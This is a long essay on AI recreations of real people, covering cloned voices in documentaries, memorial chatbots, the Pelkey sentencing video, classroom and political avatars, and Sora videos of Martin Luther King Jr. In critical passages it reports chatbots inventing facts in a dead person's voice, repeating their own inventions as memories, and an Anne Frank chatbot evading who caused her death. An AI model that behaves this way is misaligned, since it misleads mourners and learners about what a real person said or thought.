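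One linking sentence does little harm, but it shows that somebody else wrote at least part of the script. BBC Studios' *The Mystery of Agatha Christie’s Writing Methods Brought to Life* describes scholars who "pieced together" Christie's words from letters, interviews and writings, and The Scholarly Kitchen calls the result "a reliable synthesis" of her views. A synthesis can be faithful to her advice and still place a remark from one letter next to a passage from her autobiography, as if she had said them together. Such a script is closer to the fourth grade, edited words in the first person, than to a straight reading.

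The estate's actual condition was narrower and more believable than that, requiring all the tips and guidance to come directly from Christie, according to Engadget's *The BBC used AI (and an actor)*. The makers say they did not use AI to fill gaps or guess what she might have advised. "Her advice, in a script by scholars" would have been an accurate description. Subscribers also get a 78-page transcript, and adding a reference beside each passage would show them which sentences are hers.

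### Guidelines for documentaries

The main guidance for film-makers comes from the Archival Producers Alliance, a group of producers who research and license historical material. They organised in 2023 after seeing productions use AI to make fake archive images. The group's *Best Practices for Use of Generative AI in Documentaries* (2024) does not forbid synthetic voices. It asks film-makers who want to simulate a real person to look for a genuine recording first, get consent where appropriate, take extra care when the person cannot consent, and consider whether the simulation could damage the historical record.

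The Alliance values primary sources because people made them at a particular moment, so a historian can ask who made them and why. It says AI material has "perceived authority, yet no accountability of authorship". That complaint fits an invented photograph better than Bourdain's email, which has a known author and recipient. The audio version is the problem, because someone could copy the cloned line out of the film and pass it on as a recording of Bourdain. The Alliance warns that synthetic material may muddy the record in this way.

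The guidelines also recommend keeping a source in its original medium or telling the audience about the change. Their example is a photograph that AI turns into footage, which could wrongly imply that a film camera was present. An email turned into audio can mislead in the same way, by implying that its writer recorded themselves reading it.

The Alliance suggests disclosing AI use through on-screen labels, a distinctive frame, or a narrator who mentions the AI. It advises against relying only on a notice at the beginning or end, since people share excerpts and join programmes late. Anyone who starts with the third episode, for example, will miss the Warhol notice. The production team should also keep a cue sheet that lists each synthetic element with the software version, the prompts, the reference recordings and where it appears. For a cloned reading, it would make sense to add the source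 document and any words the editors changed.

These principles are not binding, but in PBS's *Archival Producers Alliance Develops Guidelines for AI Use in Documentaries*, the Alliance's directors say they hoped that funders, broadcasters and festivals would adopt them in their own requirements. The Alliance has since published a Tool Kit for tracking and crediting synthetic material. Squire (2026) describes the Tool Kit in *Spotlight on Work of the Archival Producers Alliance*, published in the Producers Guild of America's magazine.

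### Living speakers

Squire's main example avoids most of the problems with Bourdain and Christie, because the speaker is alive. For the documentary *On Top*, the director Haley Watson wanted a participant named Jaime to read from their old diaries. Jaime had since transitioned and begun taking hormones, and their voice had changed. Watson used an ElevenLabs tool to recreate the earlier voice from old recordings. Jaime then read the entries aloud, and the tool kept the inflections of that reading.

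Jaime wrote the words, performed them and took part throughout, so they could object to any line that sounded wrong. However, the voice is from before the transition and the emphasis is from years later, when Jaime, looking back, may read a frightened entry more gently than they would have at the time. Viewers should know that, but it's a much smaller problem than a stranger deciding how a dead person felt.

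People who expect to lose their speech, for example to motor neurone disease, can use cloning for everyday conversation. They have two main options. In message banking, they record whole phrases while they still can, and a device plays them back on request. In voice banking, they record enough speech to build a synthetic voice that reads whatever they type. Lavan and colleagues mention that cloning can make these devices sound more like their users.

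Suppose a father always greets his daughter with "Here comes trouble." Message banking preserves the phrase exactly as he says it, including the mock groan in front. But with recordings alone, he can't ask about the exam she sat this morning unless he happened to record that question. A synthetic banked voice can ask it, though when it says the greeting, the groan will probably be missing or wrong. Many people would want both the recordings and the synthetic voice.

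Message banking uses the same technology as a recorded answer, but the father picks the clip himself in reply to something he has just heard. This avoids the archives' main difficulty, which is that software may match a person's words to the wrong question. With voice banking, he writes every sentence and endorses it by pressing the button, and he can say so if the device gets the tone wrong, so it would be odd to say that it puts words in his mouth.

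That would change after his death, because his family might still have the voice model and could use it to speak a stranger's sentences as easily as his own. Permission to use the voice for his own conversation does not cover other people's words, so he would have to decide separately whether to allow them.

### What the voice adds

In the grandmother's line to her sister, "I can't say I think it is right," stress on the first "I" suggests that she speaks only for herself and that others may disagree. Stress on "say" makes her sound as if she is holding something back. If the stress falls on "right", she might be about to admit that the divorce was necessary anyway. Every version uses exactly the words she wrote. Text-to-speech has to use one, and Maya will hear it in the voice she associates with her grandmother's real opinions.

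Rosner reasonably replies that writers give up control over delivery once others read their words, and that even silent reading involves interpretation. In Ken Burns's documentary about the American Civil War, the actor Sam Waterston reads Abraham Lincoln's letters and chooses where to pause, and nobody complains. The critic Jason Sheehan, whom Limbong quotes, compares *Roadrunner* to that documentary.

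But viewers know that Waterston is an actor reading Lincoln's words, so they can discount his pauses. With a cloned voice, they are likely to attribute the pauses to the person who wrote the words, and may still do so an hour into the film even if it opened with a notice.

They may also come to believe in an event that never happened. The Forward's *The dangerous disrespect of making Anthony Bourdain speak from the dead* describes the critic hearing the email and wondering, "Why would Bourdain have entered the booth to read this?" The critic thought he might have been recording a memoir before he died. Bourdain had confided his unhappiness to one friend, but the film made him seem to be performing it for an audience. Choe was already reading the email on camera, and Neville could have let him finish.

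Outside knowledge can prevent this kind of mistake. In 2020 artists made a synthetic Richard Nixon deliver the speech his staff had prepared in case the Apollo 11 astronauts died on the Moon. The text is real, but Nixon never gave the speech. Karen Hao, a technology journalist whom Rosner interviewed, considered it a successful use of the technology. Most viewers know that the astronauts came home, so they can work out that the broadcast never took place, but they have no such knowledge about a private email.

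The Christie course gives Christie a new manner as well as a voice. Keene, who studied the recordings, describes Christie as "very shy and feisty" and says she didn't really like being interviewed. In the course, the recreated Christie talks to the camera for two and a half hours with an ease that comes from Keene, though the advice may well be Christie's own.

Folta asks why the BBC didn't let Keene play Christie, as actors have always played historical figures. That would have conveyed Christie's thoughts on plotting just as well and misled fewer people. Prichard answers that the advice will reach more people if it seems to come from Christie, which is a fair commercial reason if the labelling is clear.

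Maya misses her grandmother's voice, which is a better reason to use a clone than reach. A careful service could show her the letter while the clone reads it, and offer the disputed sentence in both a stern and a rueful tone. Hearing both would make it obvious that the tone came from the software, and she could decide which one sounded like her grandmother.

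## The case for new speech for the bereaved

A cloned voice that only reads Maya her grandmother's letters cannot reply when she talks about her parents' divorce. Defenders of generated speech for the bereaved would let software write that reply. They mostly have in mind private conversations in which mourners know that a persona chatbot is producing the words.

### Comfort and last wishes

Many mourners already talk to the dead. Morris and Brubaker cite research on people who speak at a graveside or write messages on online memorials, and grief researchers generally consider these practices healthy. The mourner usually imagines the answer. A defender of new speech can argue that a chatbot only helps the mourner imagine it, much as a photograph helps someone remember a face. Morris and Brubaker, however, think it is unclear how an actual reply would affect someone's grief, because the dead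 do not normally answer.

In the best-known early case, Joshua Barbeau used Project December to simulate his late fiancée, Jessica Pereira, from old texts, Facebook messages and a short description (Shi and DiFranzo, *Beloved Afterlives*, 2026). Barbeau set up the simulation himself, so nobody was deceiving him. If an adult finds comfort in such a conversation and keeps it private, anyone who wants to stop him should have to show that it harms someone.

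The argument is stronger when the dead person asked for the chatbot. Michael Bommer, who had terminal cancer, worked with a company called Eternos on an interactive version of himself. He recorded 300 phrases for the synthetic voice and answered questions about his life and views. Eternos said the system could generate answers to new questions. An archive of recorded answers would have limited his family to questions he had already been asked. Refusing to build the chatbot to protect his dignity would have meant overriding his own judgment about it.

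Morris and Brubaker also suggest more practical uses. A chatbot might teach a widower to cook his wife's best dish, or give a great-grandchild some advice before a wedding. Teaching the dish is a good use if she wrote the recipe down, but otherwise the chatbot will probably supply a typical recipe and present it as hers.

### How a persona chatbot is built

Builders have four main methods, which they can combine. Each leaves room for invention.

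The simplest is a written description, which the builder puts in the prompt, the text that a language model reads before it writes. Maya's mother might write, "You are a warm, churchgoing grandmother who teases people and calls them 'pet'." The model fills in the rest from what it has learned about people in general. It could infer from "warm" that the grandmother would support the divorce, or from "churchgoing" that she would disapprove, though neither word records what she thought. The description is also her daughter's view of her, and may leave out whatever the two of them argued about. Barbeau's simulation relied on little more than a description and some sample messages.

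Retrieval adds passages from letters and messages to the model's prompt. The search can work as it does in a testimony archive, but the software doesn't show the matching passage to the user. Even with the 1974 letter in its prompt, the model might leave out the disapproval. When an archive's software would play a fallback reply, a persona chatbot often answers anyway because its builder has told it to stay in character.

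Further training, often called fine-tuning, changes the model itself. After her friend Roman died in an accident, the engineer Eugenia Kuyda trained a neural network on the texts he had sent her. At each point in the person's real messages, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software adjusts the model to make the actual next word more likely. It usually does this by reducing a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of that word's probability. Suppose the grandmother always followed "Thank you" with "pet". If the model gives "pet" a probability of 1%, the penalty is 4.6. When training raises the probability to 50%, the penalty falls to 0.7.

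The calculation covers only words Maya's grandmother wrote. The model learns her phrasing from it, and perhaps some of the opinions in her letters, but it isn't penalized for giving her a view on something the letters never mention. The chatbot's reply about Maya's parents would sound more like her grandmother but have no more evidence behind it.

The last method is memory of past chats. A language model does not normally retain one conversation when the next begins, so the software saves earlier chats, or a summary of them, and adds them to later prompts. This lets the chatbot ask how Maya's exam went. It can also lead the chatbot to repeat its own inventions as facts. If the chatbot mentions a honeymoon in Blackpool that never happened, the software may save that too, and a month later the chatbot can bring it up as a memory.

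Maya's remarks go into the store too. If she says that Grandma never liked her father, the chatbot may soon repeat the claim. After a year of daily conversations, the saved chats could easily be longer than the letters. A careful builder would store the chats separately and have the chatbot use only the letters as its source for facts about the grandmother.

### Seven design choices

Morris and Brubaker call a system of this kind a "generative ghost" and describe seven choices its designers face. They use "provenance" to mean who created or authorised the ghost, not a file's provenance record.

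| Choice | Options | In Maya's case |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | The person creates it, or someone else does | Her grandmother sets it up, or her mother does |
| Deployment timeline | It starts before the death or after it | Her grandmother can test it, or she never sees it |
| Anthropomorphism | It speaks as the person or about the person | "I was sorry to hear it" or "She would have been sorry" |
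| Multiplicity | One ghost or several | The whole family shares one, or Maya and her mother have different ones |
| Cutoff date | It stays fixed or evolves | It stays as she was in 2021, or it takes in the divorce and changes |
| Embodiment | Purely virtual, or with a physical or richly digital body | A typed chat, or a robot or virtual-reality figure |
| Representee type | A human or a non-human | Her grandmother, or her grandmother's dog |

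These choices affect one another. If the grandmother uses the chatbot while she is alive, she can read its replies and correct them, but her corrections will matter less if it keeps evolving for years after her death. Morris and Brubaker imagine a parent who recreates a dead child and has to decide whether the child should grow up. If it does, the software will have no records of the child as a teenager to copy.

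Having several ghosts could protect the dead person's privacy. One might discuss her religious beliefs with her husband while another kept them from a colleague. But they could tell two relatives opposite things about who should inherit her house.

### Speaking as the dead or about them

Morris and Brubaker call a ghost that speaks as the dead person a "reincarnation" and one that speaks about the person a "representation". Pronouns are the most obvious difference. Designers also choose whether the ghost uses the present or past tense, whether it has the person's name or a label such as "Fredbot", and whether it may claim to be alive or to have a soul.

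Using the third person is more honest about who is speaking. "She would have been sorry" is plainly somebody's estimate, and Maya can ask what it is based on, whereas "I was sorry" sounds like a report from the only person who could know. But a narrator that says "She loved tulips" can be just as wrong as a chatbot that says "I love tulips."

Manning and colleagues compared the two forms with 16 bereaved people aged 22 to 50. Some had lost the person within the past year, others more than 20 years earlier. Each participant described the dead person's personality and way of communicating, then spent about 20 minutes with each form in random order. They typed into a Zoom chat, where a human operator passed their messages to GPT-4, checked the replies and sent them back, usually after light editing. Each reply took 60 to 90 seconds. The participants knew the system was a simulation and had met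 the operator at the start.

Many found the first-person version more powerful than the narrator. One woman said it gave her "the closure I needed so bad". Another remembered her grandmother's promise to visit her after death and thanked the chatbot for keeping it. Some people preferred the narrator. One participant said it "felt less like impersonating", and another recognised her grandmother in its long speeches, because her grandmother had also talked at her without much dialogue. But one man disliked hearing from a stranger who claimed to represent his grandfather.

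Because participants judged replies mainly by emotional fit, even a generic line could move them. One was struck when a chatbot asked, "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?" She wondered where the question had come from. It probably came from the model's general training, since almost any caring relative might ask it. Another participant noticed Spanish endearments that her grandmother would never have used, but decided to overlook them.

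Some participants called the narrator "grandma" or "grandpa" even after it had introduced itself as speaking about their relative, while nobody treated the first-person version as a narrator. These participants hadn't necessarily forgotten what they were talking to. One participant said she didn't see the chatbot as a person but still addressed it as "you", as people also do at gravesides. Still, this suggests that designers can't rely on a chatbot's pronouns to keep mourners at a distance.

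More troublingly, participants often asked about things they had forgotten or never known about the person. GPT-4 had only a short description to work from, so if the answer wasn't there, it had to invent one or avoid the question. Someone who wants comfort may not mind a few errors about things she already knows, because she can ignore them. But when she is trying to learn something new about her grandmother, she can't tell whether the answer is wrong.

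The study shows how a first conversation can feel, but it can't show whether such chatbots help people grieve. Nobody used one for more than one session, and no comparison group spent the time looking at photographs or writing a letter. The researchers recruited through social media and personal contacts, and all participants were willing to try the technology. The operator screened out replies that a commercial service might have sent, and the labels "representation" and "reincarnation" may have shaped what people expected. The paper is also inconsistent about whom some participants had lost. For the woman who spoke of closure, it mentions a grandmother, a mother and a sister in different places.

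Several participants worried about what continued use of the chatbot would do to them or others. One thought her brother might become addicted to asking it why their relative had done something, because "no answer would ever be enough." Morris and Brubaker describe a similar risk. Mourners need time to grieve and to rebuild their lives, and they need to control when they move between the two. A chatbot that sends notifications takes away some of that control. But they also warn against treating Western ideas of healthy grief as universal, since people in some cultures routinely communicate with their ancestors.

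### The Pelkey sentencing

Relatives often believe they know what a dead person would have said, and sometimes they are probably right. The sentencing of Christopher Pelkey's killer in May 2025 tested how much authority this gives them to speak for the dead.

Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had spent two years listing what she would say in court. When she tried to write her statement, she got stuck, but she could hear her brother's voice, according to Michigan Public's *Family shows AI video of slain victim as an impact statement* (2025). OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025) reports that she contacted people from all parts of his life and gathered 48 statements besides her own. She told a television station that friends and family agreed her script for the AI video was true to him.

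The video also disclosed that it was made with AI. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes the appeal court's description of the video's opening, in which the figure called itself a "version" of Pelkey "recreated through AI". But the figure later told the judge that the video was a true representation of Pelkey, unlike the courtroom's portrayal of him.

The video moved Judge Todd Lang. PetaPixel's *Slain Man's AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025) quotes him telling the family, "you allowed Chris to speak from his heart as you saw it". The phrase "as you saw it" suggests that Lang recognised the forgiveness as Wales's reading of her brother. But the ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* also quotes him describing "his obvious forgiveness of Mr.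 Horcasitas", as if Pelkey himself had offered it. Lang knew the video was artificial and still drew a conclusion about Pelkey from it.

The judge then gave Gabriel Horcasitas the maximum sentence of 10.5 years, at least a year more than prosecutors had requested. The family had also asked for the maximum, so the words Wales wrote for her brother were more forgiving than her own position. This suggests she was honestly trying to speak for him.

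The defence lawyer, Jason Lamm, told ABC News that he had no advance notice of the video. In a report carried by WOKV, he said the court had seen a "kinder, more gentle" Pelkey than the man he argued had started the confrontation. On appeal, the state and the family replied that the video clearly credited Wales and was no different from other videos shown at sentencings, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026).

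The Arizona Court of Appeals disagreed. On September 30, 2026, it upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence because the video was unreliable, CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* reports. Horcasitas must be sentenced again.

The court was right to distrust the video. Wales knew her brother well, consulted widely and disclosed the use of AI, but none of that could establish what he would have said to the man who shot him. She could have told the judge in her own name that she thought her brother would have forgiven the man. That would have given the court the same information and made it obvious that the judgement was hers.

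Defenders of memorial chatbots can reasonably answer that Horcasitas's liberty was at stake in the courtroom, while Maya's private chat with a simulated grandmother may affect nobody else. That answer holds when Maya uses the chatbot for comfort, but not if her mother shows the family a chatbot's reply to settle an argument about the will.

### Consent from the dead and the living

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024), in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, object that most discussions consider either the dead or the bereaved and neglect how their interests conflict. They distinguish the data donor, whose messages go into the chatbot, from the data recipient, who holds those messages, and the service interactant, who talks to the chatbot. Barbeau was both recipient and interactant, and Pereira was the donor. Shi and DiFranzo found no public record that she had agreed.

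One of three fictional services that illustrate the problems lets a woman called Bianca make a free chatbot of her grandmother Laura. While Bianca is cooking her grandmother's carbonara, the chatbot recommends a food delivery company. Laura never agreed to any of this, but Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska argue that even her consent would not have been enough, because using a dead person to sell things can violate that person's dignity. When Bianca wants to say goodbye, she finds that she can delete her account but not the chatbot.

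Another service simulates a dying mother for her eight-year-old son. She agreed to this and trained the chatbot herself, but it confuses the boy by describing an in-person meeting that can never happen. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would restrict such services to adults, because no company can show that they are safe for grieving children.

In the last story, a dying man secretly makes a chatbot of himself for his grown-up children. His daughter finds it comforting at first and then exhausting. His son never opens it but gets a stream of reminders. Their father could authorise the chatbot but couldn't oblige them to use it, so Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska ask for consent from both the person being imitated and the people meant to use the chatbot. Bommer's case raises a milder form of the same issue, because his wife was unsure whether she would use his chatbot after he died.

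The ethicists Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi proposed the most direct response to the consent problem, a ban on recreating relatives and friends who never agreed to it. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska reject a ban as unworkable, partly because companies would struggle to verify consent. They would instead have the service ask its customer whether the dead person ever talked about how they wanted to be remembered. This is a weak safeguard because a grieving customer can click past the question, though it might make some people stop and think.

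Defenders can also argue that a dead person's silence is not refusal. People write letters to the dead, imagine their replies and put them into poems without asking permission. Hollanek still objects, telling a Polish news agency that such chatbots speak in a person's name without approval (Polskie Radio, 2025). The comparison with letters is fair for a chatbot that one mourner uses at home. It is less persuasive when a company charges a monthly fee for the chatbot, because the company then has a reason to keep the conversation going.

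Shi and DiFranzo raise a harder problem, which is that even clear consent applies only to a particular system at a particular time. Bommer's chatbot used outside language models along with the company's own, and any of them could change after his death. His wife might then hear replies from a system he had never tested. Control can also pass to relatives, the company can close, and the chatbot may draw on messages that other people wrote.

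Their audit of 93 services suggests that few customers could find out in advance how a company would handle such changes. Of the 53 services for dead humans, 51 published little or nothing clear about consent and authority, and 49 published little or nothing clear about how someone could object. But one researcher did most of the coding from public web pages, so a company with good private procedures could still score badly. The 53 also included 24 static memorial sites, which generate no conversation.

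Shi and DiFranzo want relatives and others affected by a chatbot to have a right to complain and get a reasoned answer, but not an automatic veto. In Maya's family, an aunt who recognised her own letters in the chatbot could ask the company to remove them. The company would have to keep a record of the disputed material, explain who had authorised its use and review the complaint. They also cite a proposal by the legal scholar Edina Harbinja and colleagues to let people refuse in advance with an enforceable "do not bot me" clause.

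Defenders of chatbots that imitate the dead can accept most limits on them. A person planning a chatbot of themselves could specify who may use it, which subjects it should avoid, whether the company may change the model, and when it should shut down. A fixed model would stay closer to what the person approved, but it would eventually become difficult to maintain. When a chatbot stops working, the family may grieve again, which Morris and Brubaker call a "second death". Project December's users faced this risk early, when OpenAI reportedly cut off the service's access to GPT-3, the model that first powered it, over safety rules. The service had to suspend operations until it had a replacement.

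Shi and DiFranzo also argue that fluent replies hide where the person's own contribution ends. For a mourner who wants comfort, that fluency is much of the appeal. Comfort and clear attribution conflict less if the software handles requests for comfort differently from questions about what the person thought. When Maya says that her parents are divorcing, a chatbot could reply, "I'm sorry, pet. That sounds miserable," and label the words as generated. If she then asks what her grandmother thought about divorce, it could show her the 1974 letter and recording 143, and tell her that her grandmother never spoke about this divorce.

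The switch would interrupt the conversation, and some mourners would dislike it. Shi and DiFranzo suggest user studies to test whether people understand the difference between recorded, retrieved and inferred speech. These studies should also test whether the chatbot still comforts people once they can see the difference.

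## The case for new speech as fiction or teaching

Defenders of invented speech as fiction or teaching see nothing dishonest in writing lines for a real person if everyone understands that the lines are made up. Writers were doing this long before computers. The defense relies on audiences who remember that the speech is invented, such as a theatre crowd or a history class. A mourner, by contrast, may want to forget for a while that software is writing her grandmother's replies.

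### Speeches in ancient histories

The Greek historian Thucydides filled his account of the war between Athens and Sparta with speeches, and explained how he composed them (1.22). He had heard some himself and learned of others from informants, but it was hard to remember any word for word. He therefore had his speakers say "what was in my opinion demanded of them by the various occasions", in Richard Crawley's translation, while keeping as close as he could to the general sense of what they really said.

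Those two aims can conflict. A general may have said something foolish when the occasion called for a clever speech, and Thucydides doesn't mark where he chose one aim over the other. He could have heard Pericles speak over the Athenian dead in the first winter of the war. But he was in exile in 416 BC, when Athenian envoys and the leaders of Melos argued in private, and he wrote their exchange as a dialogue in script form. The same notice covers both, but it comes in Book 1 and the Melian argument in Book 5, so a reader who starts there will miss it, like a viewer who starts the Warhol series at the third episode.

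Some ancient readers objected to the practice. In the second century BC, Polybius attacked the earlier historian Timaeus for composing speeches as if for a school of rhetoric instead of reporting what people had said.

One speech survives both as a record and as a historian's rewriting. In AD 48 the emperor Claudius asked the Senate to admit leading men from Gaul, and a bronze tablet found in Lyon in 1528 preserves much of his text. The historian Tacitus wrote his own version decades later. He kept the main argument, that Rome had always grown by taking in outsiders, but he shortened it, rearranged it and improved the prose. On the tablet, Claudius wanders through the early kings of Rome until someone, either Claudius himself or a heckling senator, says it is time to show the senators where his speech is going. Tacitus left that out. His readers learn what Claudius wanted, but only the tablet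 shows what it was like to listen to him.

### What told audiences that the words were invented

Students of rhetoric practised the same skill. Aphthonius's textbook, from the fourth century AD, divides the exercise by speaker. In *ethopoeia* the student writes a speech for a known person, and in *eidolopoeia* for a known person who has died. In *prosopopoeia* the student invents the speaker too. His model answer is the speech Niobe, a mother in Greek myth, would give over her dead children.

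The word "would" in such a title showed that the speech was invented. Nobody in the classroom thought Niobe had said these things, and the teacher judged only whether the speech suited her.

Orators also used the technique in court. Defending Caelius in 56 BC, Cicero blamed the prosecution on a noblewoman named Clodia. He spoke as her ancestor Appius Claudius Caecus, who had been dead for more than two centuries, and scolded her for her behaviour. The jurors could see and hear Cicero, so they knew the words were his, but the speech was still meant to damage her. An audience can recognise an invention and still be swayed by it, as the judge in the Pelkey case was.

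In all these forms the audience could tell who had invented the speech. Cicero stood in front of the jury, the student had to read out his own composition, and Thucydides put his name to his book. In Goffman's terms, the author stayed in view even while speaking as somebody else. A cloned voice and a generated face hide the author, so the makers have to add a label to tell the audience what Cicero's jury could see for itself. This is the main weakness in comparing AI recreations to the older tradition.

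### Anne Frank in the classroom

In January 2025 the German historian Henrik Schönemann tried a chatbot of Anne Frank on SchoolAI, an American classroom platform. When he asked who was responsible for her death, it steered him away from blame and toward the lessons of the past. Schönemann called the chatbot a kind of grave-robbing.

Anne Frank blamed the Germans in her diary. On 9 October 1942, after hearing about the deportations, she wrote, "Fine specimens of humanity, those Germans," and added that there was no greater enmity in the world than between Germans and Jews. The chatbot spoke mildly, like a cautious school counsellor, probably because developers had trained its model to be soothing or because it had instructions to keep classroom conversations positive.

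Calling the Anne Frank chatbot fiction doesn't excuse its evasiveness about the Nazis. A playwright who wrote the same line would face the same complaint, and a pupil who knows the words are invented may still assume the history behind them is right. The question about Anne's death also needed a different speaker, because her diary stops in August 1944 and she died in Bergen-Belsen early the next year. A character faithful to the diary could not explain her own death, but a narrator could, and would have had no reason to be evasive about the Nazis.

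Better source material might fix some of these errors. In *The Mnemonic Paradox*, Makhortykh (2026) sees possible value in personalised history lessons from chatbots that have good information, and in more responsive avatars of genocide survivors. But he also describes what he and Elizaveta Kuznetsova call "routine Holocaust distortion", in which a chatbot misrepresents the past in reply to an ordinary question. Many people are already exposed to this risk. In a 2025 survey, 18.6% of 1,000 American respondents and 12.7% of 1,000 German respondents said they had used chatbots to learn about the Holocaust.

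### What learners remember

Films offer a well-tested comparison. In *Using Popular Films to Enhance Classroom Learning* (2009), Andrew Butler and colleagues had students read accurate texts about historical topics and watch clips from feature films on the same subjects. The clips got some facts right and others wrong. A week later, students who had seen a clip remembered more of the facts on which the film and the text agreed. Where the two disagreed, they often gave the film's version, although they had read the correct one. (Specific warnings about the errors helped a good deal.)

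The students knew the feature films were fictional, but that did not protect their memory of the facts. A chatbot could do better than a film because it can answer a pupil's follow-up question. It could also do worse, because each pupil may hear different errors, and a teacher can't warn the class about mistakes she hasn't seen.

Evidence suggests that AI characters used as teachers can motivate learners. Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2022) gave learners a virtual instructor that looked like Elon Musk. Those who admired Musk felt more motivated, but their test scores did not improve. A talking Anne Frank might likewise motivate a bored pupil to keep studying without teaching them more about her.

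In the ancient exercise, the student learned by deciding what Niobe would say, whereas a chatbot composes the speech and the pupil only listens. A teacher could restore the exercise by having pupils draft Anne's answer themselves, compare it with the chatbot's, and then check both against the diary. The SchoolAI chatbot's reply would be useful in that lesson as an example of something Anne would not have written.

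### Jeanette Wolff speaks for her party

Jeanette Wolff was a Jewish Social Democrat whom the Nazis deported to Riga in 1942. She survived the camps, sat in the Bundestag, the German parliament, from 1952 to 1961, and died in 1976. In 2026 the parliamentary group of her party, the SPD, presented an AI video in which she appears to talk about her life.

Ginsburg describes an elderly woman sitting stiffly with her hands folded and two fingers twitching, speaking in an almost ghostly calm voice. "I am the only female concentration camp survivor ever to enter the German Bundestag," she says. She gives her name and says she lost almost her whole family in the Holocaust.

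The opening line shows how invented speech can turn research into testimony. The word "ever" covers the whole history of the Bundestag up to 2026, but the real Wolff could have vouched only for the part she lived to see. Somebody working today had to make that claim and check it against the records of every later parliament. In a caption, it would be a researcher's statement that other researchers could correct. When Wolff's likeness says it in the first person, it sounds like something she knew, and any mistake looks like a survivor's mistake, which Holocaust deniers could exploit.

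The caption to the photograph above Ginsburg's article criticizes Wolff's clone for producing fashionable phrases, whereas the real Wolff was full of contradictions. An AI-written summary attached to the article also contains claims of historical errors and the accusation that the SPD ignored the EU's AI regulation. The summary is poor evidence about the video because it doesn't identify any of the errors and carries a warning that it may be wrong. It also mentions that some viewers left emotional comments and others were outraged.

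The SPD did not need to invent words for Wolff. A catalogue from the Deutscher Bundestag quotes her telling parliament that people who had been in the camps could draw only one conclusion: "never again may barbed wire surround people". The party could have had an actor read that speech, or even a clearly labelled synthetic voice. Viewers would have learned what she thought was worth saying to other politicians, in angrier and more memorable words than an introduction of herself.

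Teaching material from the Deutscher Bundestag offers an openly fictional option by asking pupils to tell Wolff's life as a graphic novel. Pupils will have to make up some of the dialogue, but readers won't mistake a speech bubble for a recording, and the drawing style shows that a person made it. Every panel is visibly fictional, so this would still be clear if someone photographed a single page and posted it.

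Unlike a class of pupils, the SPD competes for votes and benefits from what Wolff appears to say. It has a good reason to honour her, since she belonged to the party, but she can't object if it has her endorse a policy she would have opposed. According to Ginsburg, other institutions are planning AI witnesses too. A museum has less to gain than a party from making its witness say something convenient, though it would still have to decide which opinions to give the witness.

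### Szymborska on the radio, King on Sora

The Polish poet Wisława Szymborska won the Nobel Prize in 1996 and died in 2012. In October 2024, OFF Radio Kraków, a public station, broadcast an "interview" in which an AI presenter asked a synthetic Szymborska about that year's Nobel laureate, Han Kang. Michał Rusinek, her former secretary and the head of her foundation, had agreed to the use of her name and thought she had enough of a sense of humour not to have minded.

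Many Polish listeners would have known that she was dead, and the station had announced that it was experimenting with AI presenters, so listeners had fairly good reason to take the speech as fiction. Much of the anger was about jobs, because the station had just stopped working with its human presenters. It ended the experiment after about a week.

The interview still falsely attributed to Szymborska an opinion about a living writer, Han Kang. Szymborska's praise would be worth something to Han Kang's publishers, and her criticism could hurt. Rusinek was well placed to judge whether Szymborska would have enjoyed the joke, but neither he nor the software could determine whether she would have admired the novels.

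In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI's video app Sora required living people's consent before users could put them in videos, but it allowed historical figures. Users made videos in which Martin Luther King Jr. wrestled Malcolm X or made monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech. King's daughter Bernice asked people to stop. On October 16, OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had paused videos of him. OpenAI acknowledged strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures but said that families should ultimately control how their relatives' likenesses appear. It also let estates ask for other historical figures to be removed.

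Hardly anyone can have believed that King wrestled Malcolm X. The audience understood the videos as invention, which is the condition that defenders of fiction usually set, but the videos were still racist mockery of a murdered man. Disclosure can prevent deception but not degradation. Satirists have always insulted the dead, and letting heirs veto every unflattering portrayal would suppress a lot of good history and comedy. But a cartoonist signs the cartoon and has to defend it, whereas a Sora user could make the same insult with King's own face and voice within minutes, often under a pseudonym. OpenAI's solution also requires an estate to notice the videos and send a request, and most dead people have nobody to do that.

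### More than 50 recreations

AlphaGalileo's *Artificially Alive* describes a study by Tom Divon and Christian Pentzold of more than 50 AI recreations of dead people from the United States, Europe, the Middle East and East Asia. They found three main uses. "Spectacularization" restages famous people as entertainment, as with new performances by Whitney Houston. "Sociopoliticization" makes victims of violence or injustice testify or protest. "Mundanization" is the everyday use of chatbots to talk to dead relatives.

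The Wolff video fits the political use, and the King videos are a crude form of spectacle. Szymborska's interview is harder to place because it is partly entertainment and partly a stunt about AI. Divon and Pentzold argue that in all three uses the dead perform what they call "spectral labor", meaning that others gain money or influence from their voices, faces and data, often without consent. One of their examples is the American activist Charlie Kirk, whose recreated figure can keep spreading his ideology to new audiences.

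A collection of cases can show that a practice exists in many countries, but not how common each kind is, because striking examples are easier to find. The idea of spectral labor is also too broad, since it covers a biographer who earns money from a dead person's letters, usually without having asked, and few people call that exploitation. The stronger complaint is about new words, because a biographer who quotes Kirk can't make him comment on next year's election.

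### When a clip loses its frame

A theatre audience buys a ticket and sits through the whole play, but someone can cut eight seconds from an online video and post them without the title, caption or surrounding programme. Whether viewers can still easily tell that it is fiction then depends on what is left in the clip.

King wrestling Malcolm X would pass this test because the content is absurd. The Szymborska interview would pass with listeners who know when she died and when Han Kang won the prize. Wolff's opening line would probably fail. It is sober and plausible, and few people today know her face, so a viewer could easily take it for an old television interview. The twitching fingers might show that it is generated, but better software will remove them. Teaching material is especially likely to fail the test, because its makers try to keep it believable.

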